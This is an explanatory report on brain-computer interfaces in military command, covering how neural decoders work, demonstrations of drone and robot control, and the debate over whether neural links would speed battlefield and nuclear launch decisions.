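# Brain-computer interfaces in military command: neural control of weapons and the speed of nuclear launch decisions

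## How brain-computer interfaces work and where they could enter a chain of command

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and turns it into commands or information for a machine. Some BCIs also send signals into the brain. Most of the work is for medical purposes. In clinical trials, people with paralysis have grasped objects with robotic limbs, and people who cannot speak have communicated through a computer. Armed forces also fund the research because a BCI might let soldiers direct a drone or a radar while their hands are busy. Supporters hope BCIs would help human commanders keep up with faster warfare. Critics worry that in a nuclear chain of command they would leave less time for doubt and weaken human control over a launch. There is no public evidence that any nuclear chain of command uses a BCI, so this part of the debate is about hypothetical scenarios.

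The first work on the human electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity at the scalp, appeared in 1929. Jacques Vidal coined the term "brain-computer interface" (BCI) in 1973, according to Binnendijk, Marler and Bartels (2020) in *Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a study for the US research institute RAND. The first person to receive an implanted BCI, in the late 1990s, had total paralysis, and implants have remained largely limited to similar patients. In December 2024 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), in its own *Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024), found that US regulators had cleared no implant for sale and that the risks of brain surgery limited trials to people with severe disabilities. China's regulator approved an implant called NEO in March 2026, and a patient in Shanghai with impaired hand function received the first commercial one on 13 July,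 as Liu (2026) reported in *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab*. Ruberry (2026), in *China ramps up brain computer interface push*, links a series of Chinese approvals that year to state subsidies and competition with Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company.

### What the electrodes record

Brain cells communicate by electrical signals, and most BCIs detect those signals with electrodes. The main design choice is how close the electrodes sit to the cells.

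An EEG cap or headband needs no surgery, but the skull filters and muffles the signal, making it hard to tell which cells are active. EEG tracks the timing of brain activity very well but locates it poorly. It also picks up interference from eye movements, muscle activity and nearby equipment, and a wearer who turns around, clenches the jaw or rides in a shaking vehicle produces plenty of it.

Surgeons can instead lay a sheet of electrodes on the surface of the brain, a method called electrocorticography (ECoG). Recording inside the skull improves the signal-to-noise ratio roughly ten to a hundred times over scalp EEG, according to *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* (2025). ECoG captures fast activity, between about 70 and 150 cycles a second, that reflects the firing of nearby cells, though it cannot single out one cell. *Minimally Invasive Brain Computer Interfaces*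 (2025) compared ECoG with less invasive placements in anaesthetised sheep. ECoG gave the best signal, with usable frequencies up to 200 cycles a second, but "peg" electrodes beneath the scalp came close, at 180. The ECoG recordings were made six to eight hours after some of the others, under prolonged anaesthesia, so the comparison may understate ECoG's advantage.

Electrodes that penetrate the brain tissue record the finest detail, down to the firing of individual cells. *From Neurons to Conversation*, a review of speech BCIs by Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026), describes the two best-known designs: the Utah array, with up to 96 silicon electrodes, and Neuralink's N1, with 1,024 electrodes on flexible threads. Implanting them requires surgery, which risks bleeding, infection and brain damage. Their performance then slowly declines as scar tissue forms, electrodes shift slightly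 and some fail. In 2020 Binnendijk and colleagues put the working life of most implanted sensors at two to five years.

Several devices fall in between. NEO reads signals from above the brain's outer membrane. Other implants sit inside a blood vessel near the brain, which avoids open surgery but gives a weaker and less specific signal. Scanners that track blood flow require no surgery, but blood flow changes too slowly for quick commands.

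A healthy officer would accept a cap far more readily than surgery, but the cap gives the poorest signal and is the most affected by movement.

### One command, step by step

Suppose an operator in an EEG cap imagines closing the right hand, the agreed signal for a drone to turn right. Imagining a movement changes the strength of certain brain rhythms, including the mu rhythm (about ten cycles a second), over the brain area that controls that part of the body. *Brain-Computer Interface Technologies in the Coming Decades* (Lance, Kerick and colleagues, 2012), a survey from the US Army Research Laboratory, describes early spelling devices that used this change to rotate an arrow through an array of letters.

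Software first removes traces of eye and muscle activity from the raw recording, keeps the frequencies of interest and combines the electrodes' signals to emphasise the relevant area. This produces a short list of numbers, such as the strength of the rhythm at each electrode over the past second.

That list goes to the decoder, the software that infers a command from the recorded signals. The simplest decoder is a weighted sum, which Khajehnejad and colleagues write as ŷ = Wx + b. Here x is the list of numbers from the brain, W is a table of weights, b is a constant and ŷ is the decoder's estimate of what the user intends. The weights are set during calibration, when the operator repeatedly imagines the right hand closing and then rests, on cue. This gives the software examples for which the intended answer, y, is known. The software then finds the weights that minimise ‖y − Wx‖² + λ‖W‖².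 The first term is the error on the examples. The second penalises large weights, which keeps the decoder from fitting noise when examples are few. Many newer decoders use neural networks instead of the weighted sum, and those for speech often add a language model that favours likely words. Khajehnejad and colleagues warn that a strong language model can produce fluent output with little support in the brain signal.

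Calibrating a decoder takes a long time because each person's signals differ, although GAO reports that artificial intelligence can shorten the process. The decoder then needs regular recalibration, because neurons' firing patterns change naturally and the cells move relative to the electrodes. A decoder that worked for a rested operator may do worse a few days later when the same operator is under stress.

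The system typically turns the decoder's estimate into a command by comparing it with a threshold. The drone turns if the estimate is above the threshold and otherwise holds its course. A low threshold makes the system quick but produces more false activations, which are commands the decoder issues when the user intended none. Raising the threshold prevents many of these but causes the system to miss more real commands.

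The drone then acts, usually with its own autopilot handling the details of flight. Because the brain signal drives the machine directly, any misreading affects what the machine does. *On the Applicability of Brain Reading for Predictive Human-Machine Interfaces in Robotics* lists this among the main drawbacks of such control, along with the concentration it demands. Finally, the operator sees the drone turn, or fail to turn, and adjusts. This feedback changes the operator's brain activity, as users learn which mental efforts the decoder picks up. Late or inconsistent feedback makes control worse.

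### Active, reactive and passive interfaces

The user controls the drone in this example through an active BCI, which responds to deliberate mental acts. A reactive BCI relies on the brain's response to something shown to the user. A passive BCI monitors a state such as fatigue or workload and issues no command on the user's behalf. *Affective Aspects of Perceived Loss of Control* attributes this classification to Zander and Kothe. The classification matters more for questions of control than the type of electrode.

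*Merging man and machine* (Koecke, 2025), a legal analysis, describes a hypothetical weapon for each type of interface that can give commands, active and reactive. Both weapons are unmanned ground vehicles with a machine gun. In the active version, the soldier looks around through the vehicle's camera, identifies a target and imagines pressing a button with the right hand, which the computer treats as the order to fire. In the reactive version, the soldier watches a rapid series of images of the surroundings, shown 200 to 500 milliseconds apart. When a target appears, the soldier's brain responds within about 250 to 500 milliseconds, and that response fires the gun. The soldier can leave this version of the system at any time but makes no separate decision to shoot.

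Koecke describes the reactive signal as subconscious, arising before the soldier is aware of the target. *Theoretical Perspective on an Ideomotor Brain-Computer Interface* treats reactive BCIs as a means of intentional action, because the user chooses which stimulus to attend to. The two accounts fit different uses. Someone spelling a word stares at the letter they want and waits for it to flash, so the intention comes before the response. Koecke's soldier has agreed in advance to look for targets in general but has formed no intention about this particular one.

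Passive BCIs have the most obvious military use. The Army Research Laboratory has worked on helmets with EEG sensors, 3D-printed to fit each wearer, and has sponsored research on predicting from EEG whether a person is drowsy or alert. Monitoring systems are also easier to build than control systems. Lance and colleagues suggest that many brain measures could become usable if an application tolerated 80 per cent accuracy or could draw on five to ten minutes of signal. Either limit might be acceptable in a system that advises an officer to rest, but neither would be acceptable in one that fires a weapon.

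### Reading from the brain and writing to it

Writing to the brain means stimulating it, with electric current or magnetic pulses for example, to produce a sensation, a movement or a change of state. It lags far behind reading from the brain. Binnendijk and colleagues describe implants that made a user feel touch as if in their own hand, and an experiment that used the same kind of stimulation to convey navigation information from a simulated aircraft. In a University of Washington study, an EEG cap read a simple signal from one person and a magnetic pulse triggered a motor response in another, which was enough for the two to share moves in a basic video game. Researchers have also passed weak currents through the scalp to try to sharpen attention, but this conveys no information about the outside world.

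These messages are tiny, and sender and receiver have to agree on their meaning beforehand. In 2020, Binnendijk and colleagues judged that transferring high-fidelity information directly into the brain was not yet feasible. *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain*, a primer from the UN's disarmament research institute (Mantellassi and Madziwa, 2025), still called brain-to-brain communication a proof of concept and placed commanders steering soldiers' behaviour through implants among the more speculative applications. A commander with a BCI would therefore still learn about an attack through eyes and ears. The device could carry information at a useful rate only in the other direction, from the person to the machine.

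### The stages of command and control

Command and control covers the people, procedures and equipment that commanders use to learn what is happening, make decisions and give orders. A simple model divides it into five stages, and BCIs fit some of them better than others. The last column of the table lists possibilities, several of which nobody has built.

| Stage | Drone operation | Nuclear decision | Where a BCI could enter |
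|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | A camera shows a vehicle | Satellites and radars register a launch | Reactive: picks out images to which an analyst's brain responds. Active: steers a sensor |
| Assess | The operator judges what the vehicle is | Officers compare sensors and judge whether the attack is real | Passive: warns that staff are tired or overloaded |
| Decide | The operator or a superior chooses to strike | The national leader chooses, usually after consulting advisers | Passive: monitors the decision-maker's state |
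| Order | The operator sends the command | An authenticated message goes to the forces | Active: an imagined movement selects or confirms an option |
| Execute | The drone manoeuvres and fires | Crews carry out the launch | Active: steers the drone. Passive: monitors the crew |

Military interest is concentrated in the first and last stages in the table. Mantellassi and Madziwa rate the control of uncrewed vehicles among the most probable military uses of BCIs. For detection, GAO gives the example of a fighter pilot who might fly by hand while directing the radar through a BCI, if the technology allowed it. There is less interest in the middle stages because no decoder reads a person's considered judgement about whether a warning is genuine. Koecke's reactive gun does not fit the table well, since a single brain response replaces the separate stages of detecting, assessing, deciding and ordering,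 which removes the moments between them when a person might have stopped.

The corresponding system for nuclear weapons is called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. It warns of attack, supports the decision to use nuclear weapons and carries the order. The American version is the best documented, and the Pentagon defines it as including "facilities, equipment, communications, procedures, and personnel". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. To assess a possible attack, the warning network uses two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar. The Department of Defense states that any use of nuclear weapons requires the president's explicit authorisation. Harvey lists among the system's functions a conference between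 the president and senior advisers, followed by an authenticated message to the forces. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes the requirement for the system as "always/never". The forces must always be able to carry out a genuine presidential order, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without such an order. A faster way to give orders would help with the "always" requirement, but it would meet the "never" requirement only if it were at least as hard to trigger by mistake as the procedure it replaced.

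### Seconds and minutes

A drone operator sees an obstacle, chooses a direction, sends the command and watches the result within seconds, then repeats the cycle, perhaps hundreds of times in one flight. A leader makes a nuclear decision once and has minutes to do it. An intercontinental missile can reach the United States in under thirty minutes, and satellites detect it within minutes of liftoff. Assessment, consultation, choice and transmission of the order must all fit into the remaining time. The leader's decision time is the part of that interval between a usable warning and the last moment when a given response is still possible.

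Much of the dispute over neural links in nuclear command depends on this difference in scale. A hypothetical BCI that saved half a second per command would cut a two-second steering loop by a quarter, and the saving would repeat with every correction. During a thirty-minute missile flight, it would save 1/3,600 of the available time, and only once. A device could save more if it shortened the minutes that officers and leaders spend taking in and comparing information, but that would require either writing far more complex information to the brain than a felt touch or a prearranged signal, or persuading people to compare less.

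## What has been built: neural control of drones, aircraft and robots

People have used BCIs to fly simulated jets, steer small drones and send a robot dog to a chosen spot. Most of these were research demonstrations with one or a few users, and in most of them the machine performed much of the task automatically. Implants have given the most precise control, but most devices meant for soldiers use caps or headbands.

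### Flying with an implant

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, supported two early sets of simulated flights. The pilot in 2015 was Jan Scheuermann, who had quadriplegia caused by a degenerative disease (Smithsonian Magazine, *A Paralyzed Woman Operated a Flight Simulator Using Only Her Thoughts*). *Flight simulation using a Brain-Computer Interface* (Kryger, Wester and colleagues, 2017) describes the experiment. Scheuermann had two 96-electrode arrays in her motor cortex, the brain area that controls movement, and used a decoder built for moving a robotic arm. Over six sessions the researchers changed the type of plane, the view and the control settings to find what worked best, and she learned to fly both a jet and a propeller plane. They judged her success qualitatively, by whether she could perform the requested manoeuvres,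 hold a flight path and avoid dives, spins and crashes.

A later comparison in *A high-performance brain–computer interface for finger decoding and quadcopter game control* (Willsey, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes a more modest achievement. She controlled two dimensions of movement while the thrust stayed constant, and flew through 10 of 11 rings set close together on a nearly straight path. The videos suggest that the flight needed to be more stable.

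DARPA made the other set of flights public in September 2018, and Defense One reported them in *It's Now Possible To Telepathically Communicate with a Drone Swarm* (2018). The swarm consisted of three simulated aircraft. A DARPA spokesman said in The Daily Beast's *The Pentagon's Wild Plan for Mind-Controlled Drones* that Nathan Copeland, a volunteer with an implant, steered the lead aircraft and kept two unmanned ones in formation with it. The spokesman dated the trials to between June 2016 and January 2017, but DARPA's Justin Sanchez said they took place a "handful of months ago", according to a copy of the Defense One article on sdquebec.ca.

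Copeland's implant also sent signals into the brain, and Sanchez said the other planes could detect something and pass a signal back to the pilot. The Defense One article compared this to a telepathic conversation, which overstates the exchange because little information can yet be written to the brain. In *The U.S. Military Is Working on Mind-Control for Drones*, Axe (2018) judged that direct control of several sophisticated drones, with full two-way communication, was still a long way off.

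Willsey and colleagues ran a far better documented test, with a virtual quadcopter (a drone with four rotors). Their participant was a 69-year-old man with a spinal cord injury who had only slight, non-functional movement in his limbs. He lay in bed facing a screen, and two 96-electrode arrays recorded from the part of his motor cortex that controls the hand. When he tried to move his fingers, a neural network turned the signals into movements of a virtual hand, whose fingers steered the drone. The thumb moved it forwards, backwards, left or right. The index and middle fingers together made it climb or descend, and the ring and little fingers together turned it.

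The position of each finger set a speed, so he could cross open space quickly or make small corrections. The software helped him steer in one way, by moving a finger to its neutral position when it came close, so that the drone did not drift unless he meant to move it.

The participant completed an obstacle course 12 times in one day, taking 222 seconds on average. In a freer test, he flew through 28 randomly placed rings in ten minutes. He said that when he moved his little finger, the other virtual fingers sometimes followed, and the drone went down and to the left instead of just left. On each of the two days of flight tests, he spent roughly half an hour training the decoder before producing the results the researchers reported.

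Implants have since worked for long periods without engineers present. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (2026) reports that a paralysed man used one at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, to speak through a computer and move a cursor. He used it to do a full-time job. Nobody has published a comparable record for control of a vehicle, where a misread signal is harder to undo than a mistyped word.

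### Flying with a cap

Control through a cap is much coarser. At the University of Minnesota, volunteers in EEG caps flew a small drone by imagining hand movements. Imagining a right fist made it turn right and imagining both fists made it rise, according to Scientific American's *How to Fly a Model Helicopter Using Only Your Thoughts*. Willsey and colleagues report that the volunteers flew through 3.1 rings in four minutes, while people using a keyboard managed 12.0. They put their own system at more than six times the performance of the cap. That figure is based on their participant's best run, counts rings he flew around as well as through, and compares two different courses. The comparison between cap and keyboard is fairer, and keyboard users flew through nearly four times as many rings.

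At the Technical University of Munich, seven people in EEG headsets controlled a flight simulator, according to Vice's *Brain-Controlled Flight Is a Thing Now*. Simulators and small indoor drones suit this kind of test because a wrong turn does little harm.

Researchers can compensate for the weak signal by adding an ordinary controller. In 2016 Panagiotis Artemiadis of Arizona State University had a single operator guide three drones through a narrow loop. Mobility Engineering's *Drone Control* describes a hybrid interface that combined EEG with a joystick, so the flight does not show what EEG could do alone. DARPA supported this project too, according to Fortune's *Mind-Controlled Drones Are Coming, Researcher Says* (2017).

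In *A Low-complexity Brain-computer Interface for High-complexity Robot Swarm Control* (2022), which the US Air Force partly funded, Canal, Diaz-Mercado and colleagues asked the user for as little information as possible. Their software held 60 formations for a group of ten robots, arranged in a fixed order like words in a dictionary. Each formation was a triangle, square or pentagon of a certain size in a certain place. The robots first formed the shape in the middle of the list. The user imagined moving the left hand if the shape they wanted came earlier in the list, or the right hand if it came later. The software then revised its estimate of which shape the user wanted, the robots formed a new shape, and the user answered again.

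With perfect readings, six answers would be enough to pick out one formation, because six halvings distinguish 64 possibilities. EEG readings are far from perfect, so the software never rules out half the list. If the chance of misreading an answer is p, the software multiplies the probability of every formation on the indicated side by 1 − p and of every formation on the other side by p, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. In the experiment 21.8 per cent of the answers were wrong, and at that error rate one answer makes the indicated side only about 3.6 times as likely as the other. The process stops when one formation is probable enough or after 50 answers.

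Only one person, the paper's first author, used the full system. In 70 trials with simulated robots, he reached exactly the right formation 75.7 per cent of the time, compared with 1.67 per cent for guessing. The process was slow because each answer required five seconds of imagining, and the middle third of the trials took 13 to 18 answers. That is 65 to 90 seconds, not counting pauses and the time the robots took to move. His error rate also rose during a trial, possibly because he was tired, until it approached chance.

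The success rate leaves out an eighth day, when he gave up after three trials because he felt he had completely lost the ability to issue commands. Canal and colleagues say they omitted it because they were testing the method with a properly working EEG decoder. For a military user, a day when the decoder stops working would be one of the most important results. The author demonstrated two successful trials with physical robots.

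The difficulty was getting a simple "earlier" or "later" out of the brain, not applying the rules of the dictionary. When Canal and colleagues asked 150 people online to put pairs of shapes in order by clicking, without a BCI, the median score was 99.3 per cent.

### Choosing from a set of signals

Many of the devices closest to military use are reactive BCIs that offer the user a menu of options. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS) built one for a four-legged robot. In ASME's *AI Helps Soldiers Bark Orders Telepathically to Robot Dogs*, Cecere describes its use by Australian soldiers and names the Australian Army and the country's Defence Science and Technology Group as partners. The soldier looks at one of several flickering squares, each representing a destination. Sensors on the head pick up the brain's response, and the robot walks to the chosen place. The system identified the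 choice with up to 94 per cent accuracy. UTS says the Defence Innovation Hub provided $1.2 million in funding, and the university's *Advancing biosensor tech and brain-computer interfaces* (2023) announced a further defence contract that August.

Jolivet (2025), in *The Future Interface of Neurotechnologies, Security and Drone Warfare*, expects brain-machine interfaces to be "essential" in developing land-based military drones. The Australian trial showed only that a soldier could pick a destination without holding a controller, while the robot's own software controlled its walking.

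The British defence company Ultra has shown a similar system for drones. The user looks at icons, and a device at the back of the head picks up the response of the visual cortex. Professional Security's *Drone control by thought at 3CDSE* reports that at one conference, where the drone sat on a table on the stage, a company representative said seven-year-olds had flown it at a science event. This suggests that the system is easy to use, but also that the task was simple. Ultra later demonstrated drone control at a soldier technology conference in London, according to Shephard Media's *Could mind control drones be about to enter the battlefield?*. When DroneDJ's *Mind control UK firm develops drone brain piloting tech* (2021) covered the prototype, it was not publicly known whether any military or police force had adopted it.

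Soldiers may need to look away from flickering squares and icons, which a system that uses touch allows. In a 2026 study in *Nature Communications*, Jia and colleagues strapped four small vibrators to each participant's arms and assigned a different robot command to each vibrator, so the user had only four signals to choose from. The vibrators buzzed in random order, and attending to one of them produced a brain response that the decoder could recognise. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists created a Doctor Octopus-inspired brain interface for controlling robotic arms*, reports that participants directed extra robotic arms this way while balancing a ball on a tray with their own hands.

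### Military programmes

DARPA tried to get a good brain signal without surgery. It launched the Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology programme (N3) in 2018 and funded six teams in 2019, according to ASIS International's *Thought-Controlled Drones*. DARPA's *Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology* describes the aim as a portable device that could both read from the brain and write to it, and that able-bodied service members could use without an operation. The agency listed control of drones and cyber defence systems among the possible uses. The programme's manager, Al Emondi, explained the programme in Battelle's *Mind-Controlled Drones and Robots* (2021) by saying that future conflicts might move too fast for people to manage with existing technology.

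There appears to be no public report of a service member controlling a vehicle with an N3 device. Later demonstrations, including the robot dog and the virtual quadcopter, used EEG or surgical implants, which N3 was meant to improve on. The programme may have advanced the underlying science, but its public record does not show that the device DARPA wanted exists.

On 10 February 2026 Alona Barnea, who heads the neurotechnology division of Israel's defence ministry, told a conference in Tel Aviv that researchers were working on "using the brain to communicate with drones". In CTech's *We are working on using the brain to communicate with drones*, she also describes studies of how one person might manage a swarm. But in her list of the division's main areas of work, the entry on brain-machine interfaces refers to tools based on eye movements and muscle signals, which are hands-free but do not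 read the brain. The unclassified projects in Ynet's *Flying drones with your eyes* also include systems controlled by the eye muscles and systems that read silent speech through electrodes on the face.

Barnea told Ynet that, with training, people could learn to use their brain activity to issue "simple commands like left, right or forward". Barnea also said that ideas that had sounded like science fiction five years earlier were in "advanced trials", but gave no results and didn't say which projects had reached that stage. An opinion article in The Jerusalem Post went much further, claiming that the technology would bypass the motor cortex and cut reaction times from seconds to milliseconds. The article offered no data, and its description conflicts with Barnea's account, in which the method starts from the motor cortex.

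There is little public evidence about Chinese military work on neural control. In December 2021 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and eleven of its institutes. It cited support for the Chinese military that included "purported brain-control weaponry", but did not describe any such weapon. The phrase could refer to a weapon that someone controls through a BCI or to one that acts on an enemy's brain. *Two-way brain-computer interface enables users to pilot drones with thoughts* (Buntz, 2025) reports that Chinese university researchers have flown a drone by BCI. This is evidence of technical ability, but it does not show whether the Chinese military has a weapon of this kind. Proof that an air force used brain stimulation to treat pilots' fatigue would not show that it could control weapons by BCI either, because stimulation may change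 how well a pilot works but sends no command to the aircraft.

The same distinction applies to the US Air Force's headphone study, which involves a passive BCI that steers nothing. In a $1.2 million project described by Marine Corps Times, the company Neurable and the Air Force are studying whether headphones fitted with electrodes can track service members' "cognitive fitness". Neurable's consumer headphones have 12 EEG sensors and report on focus and fatigue (White, 2026, *Brain-sensing headphones know when your focus starts to drift*). The concerns this technology raises are about privacy. *AI-powered military neurotech* (Sternstein, 2026) reports that scientists worry the ability to monitor a soldier's mental state may outpace the ability to protect the data. NATO's innovation programme has backed similar work by the company Cogitat, which tested a headset for telling whether trainee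 pilots were focused or distracted (NATO DIANA, *How can decoding brain waves help train pilots and surgeons?*).

### The NeuroDoctrine flight

In late September 2026 a start-up called NeuroDoctrine flew three small commercial drones from a courtyard in Manchester. The pilot had no screen, joystick or voice link, and stood with his hands in his pockets. He wore a headband whose dry pins recorded EEG over the visual cortex, and the commands went to the drones by Bluetooth. The fullest public account is Nexithon Technologies' *NeuroDoctrine flew three drones with a thought. The test file is empty* (2026), a secondary report that takes at least one of its figures from the magazine *National Defense*.

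The pilot triggered a pre-programmed task, and the drones' own software flew them through it. He did not steer moment by moment. The company's founder, Zied Tayeb, says fitting the system to a new person takes about six hours.

NeuroDoctrine makes much larger claims on its website: 98 per cent accuracy, a delay of under 300 milliseconds and more than 500 systems per operator. It has not published test data for any of these claims or named a customer or trial partner. Nobody outside the company has said how many people have used the headband. Its advisers and investors include a former science director of US Special Operations Command and a retired American general. Their involvement suggests the company understands its market, but it is not evidence that the headband works.

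The accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many commands the pilot could choose from, since guessing between two would be right half the time. Readers would also need to know whether the test included periods when the pilot wanted to do nothing, because a decoder can produce false activations during them. Even at 98 per cent accuracy, one command in fifty would be wrong, so a pilot who sent a command every ten seconds would see an error about every eight minutes.

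The claimed delay of under 300 milliseconds depends on when timing starts. Canal and colleagues needed four seconds of EEG to decode each imagined movement. Reactive systems are faster, but the brain response that Koecke's hypothetical gun relies on appears about 250 to 500 milliseconds after the image does. A delay of under 300 milliseconds from the pilot's choice to the drone's response would be remarkable for a dry-electrode headband. The figure is easier to believe if it covers only the software's processing time after it receives the signal.

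The claimed ratio of 500 systems per operator depends little on reading the brain. If one command starts a pre-programmed task, it can go to 500 drones as easily as to three, provided the drones can coordinate among themselves. In Canal and colleagues' experiment, the user likewise chose a formation for the whole group and the robots assigned the individual positions. A large number of drones per operator would therefore show how good the swarm software was. Nexithon Technologies lists ten as the largest number NeuroDoctrine has flown together.

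The claims may still be true, and an independent trial could settle most of them if it reported the number of users, the commands available, the errors of each kind and the delay from start to finish. Until then, the flight is good evidence that a person can start a drone task with a headband, which earlier systems had already made plausible. Like NeuroDoctrine, Cryptolab offers a drone-control headband. Its product listing, *BrainWaves (Drone)*, mentions evaluation by defence partners but keeps the clients' names confidential.

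### Few commands and capable machines

The less information a BCI can extract, the more the machine has to do by itself. A headband that can distinguish four signals cannot steer a drone through a gap, but it can signal the start to a drone programmed to fly through by itself. Designers therefore give the user a short menu of commands and leave the details to the machine's software. Implants relax this limit. The man with the virtual quadcopter, for example, had continuous control of four kinds of movement. But implant users still often share control with software. The review *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation* describes a patient with six electrode arrays who used two robotic arms to eat with a knife and fork. The researchers had programmed some of the movements in advance, and the patient completed 85 per cent of the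 two-handed tasks.

Better drones make this kind of control more practical, but they also weaken the case for using a BCI. If the operator only has to choose one of four tasks, a button or a spoken word would usually work. A BCI is worth using only when the operator's hands and voice are busy or unusable.

The decoders also need frequent recalibration. Nexithon Technologies lists daily calibration for the Arizona State system and calibration in every session for the Australian one. The user in Canal and colleagues' study trained the decoder at the start of each day, and one day had to train it again halfway through. An army could fit six hours of calibration into a training course if the results lasted, but repeating it whenever a soldier changed headsets, slept badly or handed over to someone else would be much harder.

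All the demonstrations of vehicle control described here took place in laboratories, simulators, trials or public shows, and none of the published accounts describes use in combat. This is limited evidence that the technology has not been used in combat, because armed forces do not publish everything they test. The existence of Barnea's department in Israel, for example, was secret until a few weeks before the Ynet interview.

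## Why some militaries want neural command, and why others doubt it will matter

Supporters of neural command argue that machines are making combat too fast for people to follow, and that handing decisions to the machines would be unsafe or would leave nobody accountable for them. They conclude that the link between person and machine has to get faster. Doubters reply that healthy people already give orders quickly with their hands and voices, and that autonomous machines need fewer orders anyway. They also expect slow calibration and uncertain reliability to discourage the use of BCIs more than any gain in speed encourages it.

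### The keep-pace argument

Binnendijk and colleagues set out the supporters' argument in their 2020 study for RAND. They expected future soldiers to have more data to absorb, less time for each decision and more robots to supervise. Artificial intelligence would sort some of the data, but it would also speed up the fighting, and each side would look for ways to decide sooner than the other. Military writers often describe this contest using the OODA loop, in which a fighter observes, orients, decides and acts.

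In the most extreme forecast, fighting would move too fast for humans to make decisions. Binnendijk and colleagues report that some Chinese scholars call this a "battlefield singularity" and some American scholars call it "hyperwar". They write that if the forecast is right, a BCI may be "the only way" for people to remain effectively involved in wartime decisions. The side that joined people to machines best would then hold the central strategic advantage. But they say it is unclear whether a decision made that quickly would leave room for reasonable moral judgement.

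A BCI might save time when a person acts. *Warfare at the speed of thought* (2025), an article on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, says that removing the lag between brain activity and a physical action, such as reaching for a weapon or shouting a warning, might save "critical milliseconds, or even seconds". In its example, a BCI detects a soldier's intention to manoeuvre before the body moves, so an automated system starts evading sooner. A BCI might also save time when a person takes in information, if software could send its analysis of a drone's pictures straight to the operator's brain. Binnendijk and colleagues treat this as a theoretical possibility. Nobody can yet send more than very simple messages to the brain.

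General James Rainey of US Army Futures Command shares the worry about pace in his foreword to *Human, Machine, War* (Wright, Miklaucic and Veazie, 2025), a collection from the US Air Force's Air University. He expects robotic systems to fight each other "at machine speed" soon, and thinks that laws, ethics, institutions and individual behaviour have struggled to keep up with the digital revolution. A headset would speed up few of these. Rainey thinks success depends on the quality of the interface between people and technology, but his remedy is to give units new equipment early and let them learn by using it. Machines would take over risk and work, and people would concentrate on judgement, including the decision to use lethal force.

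Supporters also want to free the operator's hands and let one person direct many machines. Alona Barnea, the Israeli defence ministry's head of neurotechnology, wants commanders to be able to give orders without letting go of a weapon. A Jerusalem Post opinion article that quotes her describes a hypothetical attack by 500 cheap drones, in which "the human operator is the bottleneck" and a BCI lets one person guide a defensive swarm. Existing controls may not allow this. Binnendijk and colleagues cite a 2009 NATO study that called the goal of one operator controlling several vehicles "at best, very ambitious".

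Rivalry between the United States and China adds to the pressure. The United States could lose its lead in enhancing soldiers' brains, according to an article in War on the Rocks, a defence policy outlet. The article notes that China's National University of Defense Technology has explored BCIs for teams of people and machines, but also that neuroenhancement has not yet reached military use.

### RAND's game

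In July 2018, Binnendijk and colleagues ran a one-day table-top game to find out whether military users would want BCIs. The players were a small group of technical specialists, serving and former officers, and experts on military affairs. Each had poker chips representing seven imagined capabilities:

- making decisions jointly with a machine
- controlling machines directly
- communicating from brain to brain
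- monitoring people's performance
- enhancing mental performance
- enhancing physical performance
- training

The players then considered two infantry missions in a city. For each of six military functions, such as intelligence, firepower and supply, they placed chips on the one or two capabilities they would use, or on none if they preferred traditional methods. They compared their choices, and two RAND analysts playing the adversary described how to exploit those choices. The researchers chose urban infantry combat as a hard test because infantry soldiers tend to be sceptical of new technology.

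The first mission was to clear a building, and the players mostly wanted better communication. One said the unit's leader would need to know who was scared or dead without spending time talking. The players had some debate about what a BCI would offer that a radio didn't. Many of those with operational experience stressed that the shooter would still be a person with a rifle, because the task needed judgement and accountability. The second mission was an ambush with a casualty to evacuate, and it assumed the technology of about 2040. The players were more interested this time in controlling several robots and aircraft at once. Across both missions, they favoured joint decision-making, direct control and physical enhancement.

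Binnendijk and colleagues concluded that BCIs could probably be useful even to infantry. The game only weakly supports this, because it tested what experts would choose if the imagined devices worked. Each player had 21 chips and at most 12 places to put them, and the rules did not account for surgery, training or calibration. Joint decision-making, one of the favourite capabilities, relied partly on sending sensor data into the brain. One player complained that some of the capabilities were too vague to judge. The researchers warn against overstating the results of a single game, and one of them, Tim Marler, told Breaking Defense that BCIs needed much more work before they became mainstream.

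The game is even weaker evidence about senior commanders. The players expected BCIs to have many uses in managing a larger battle, but thought those uses would be quite different from the ones they had discussed.

### Someone to hold responsible

Supporters of neural command have to explain why people should stay in the decision at all, since removing them would be faster. Zied Tayeb, the founder of the drone-headband company NeuroDoctrine, argues that fully autonomous systems cannot be trusted with weapons and that people, unlike robots, learn on the battlefield in real time. Nexithon Technologies links the case against full autonomy to accountability, because a person must still be able to answer for a machine's choice of target. Tayeb's company would profit if armies agreed with him, but the argument for keeping people involved also fits British policy, which since 2022 has required "context-appropriate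 human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets.

*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that a Russian drone guided by experimental AI killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. Flying with no link to a person, it failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. The operators had chosen a category of target but not the victims. International criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, so Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks a commander is unlikely to be prosecuted for unforeseeable deaths of this kind.

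A BCI would not have helped in that case, because there was no link to carry a command. Castellanos-Jankiewicz is also skeptical of closer connections between soldiers and machines. He expects neural enhancement to make it even harder to distinguish the operator from the weapon, and proposes a treaty that would impose duties on states and make the companies that build the systems liable.

A simpler problem with Tayeb's argument is that an operator using a joystick or touchscreen is at least as accountable as one wearing a BCI headband, and a button press is easier to verify than a decoded brain signal. Accountability is a good reason to keep a person in the decision, but it favours a BCI only if ordinary controls are too slow or out of reach.

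### The hands objection

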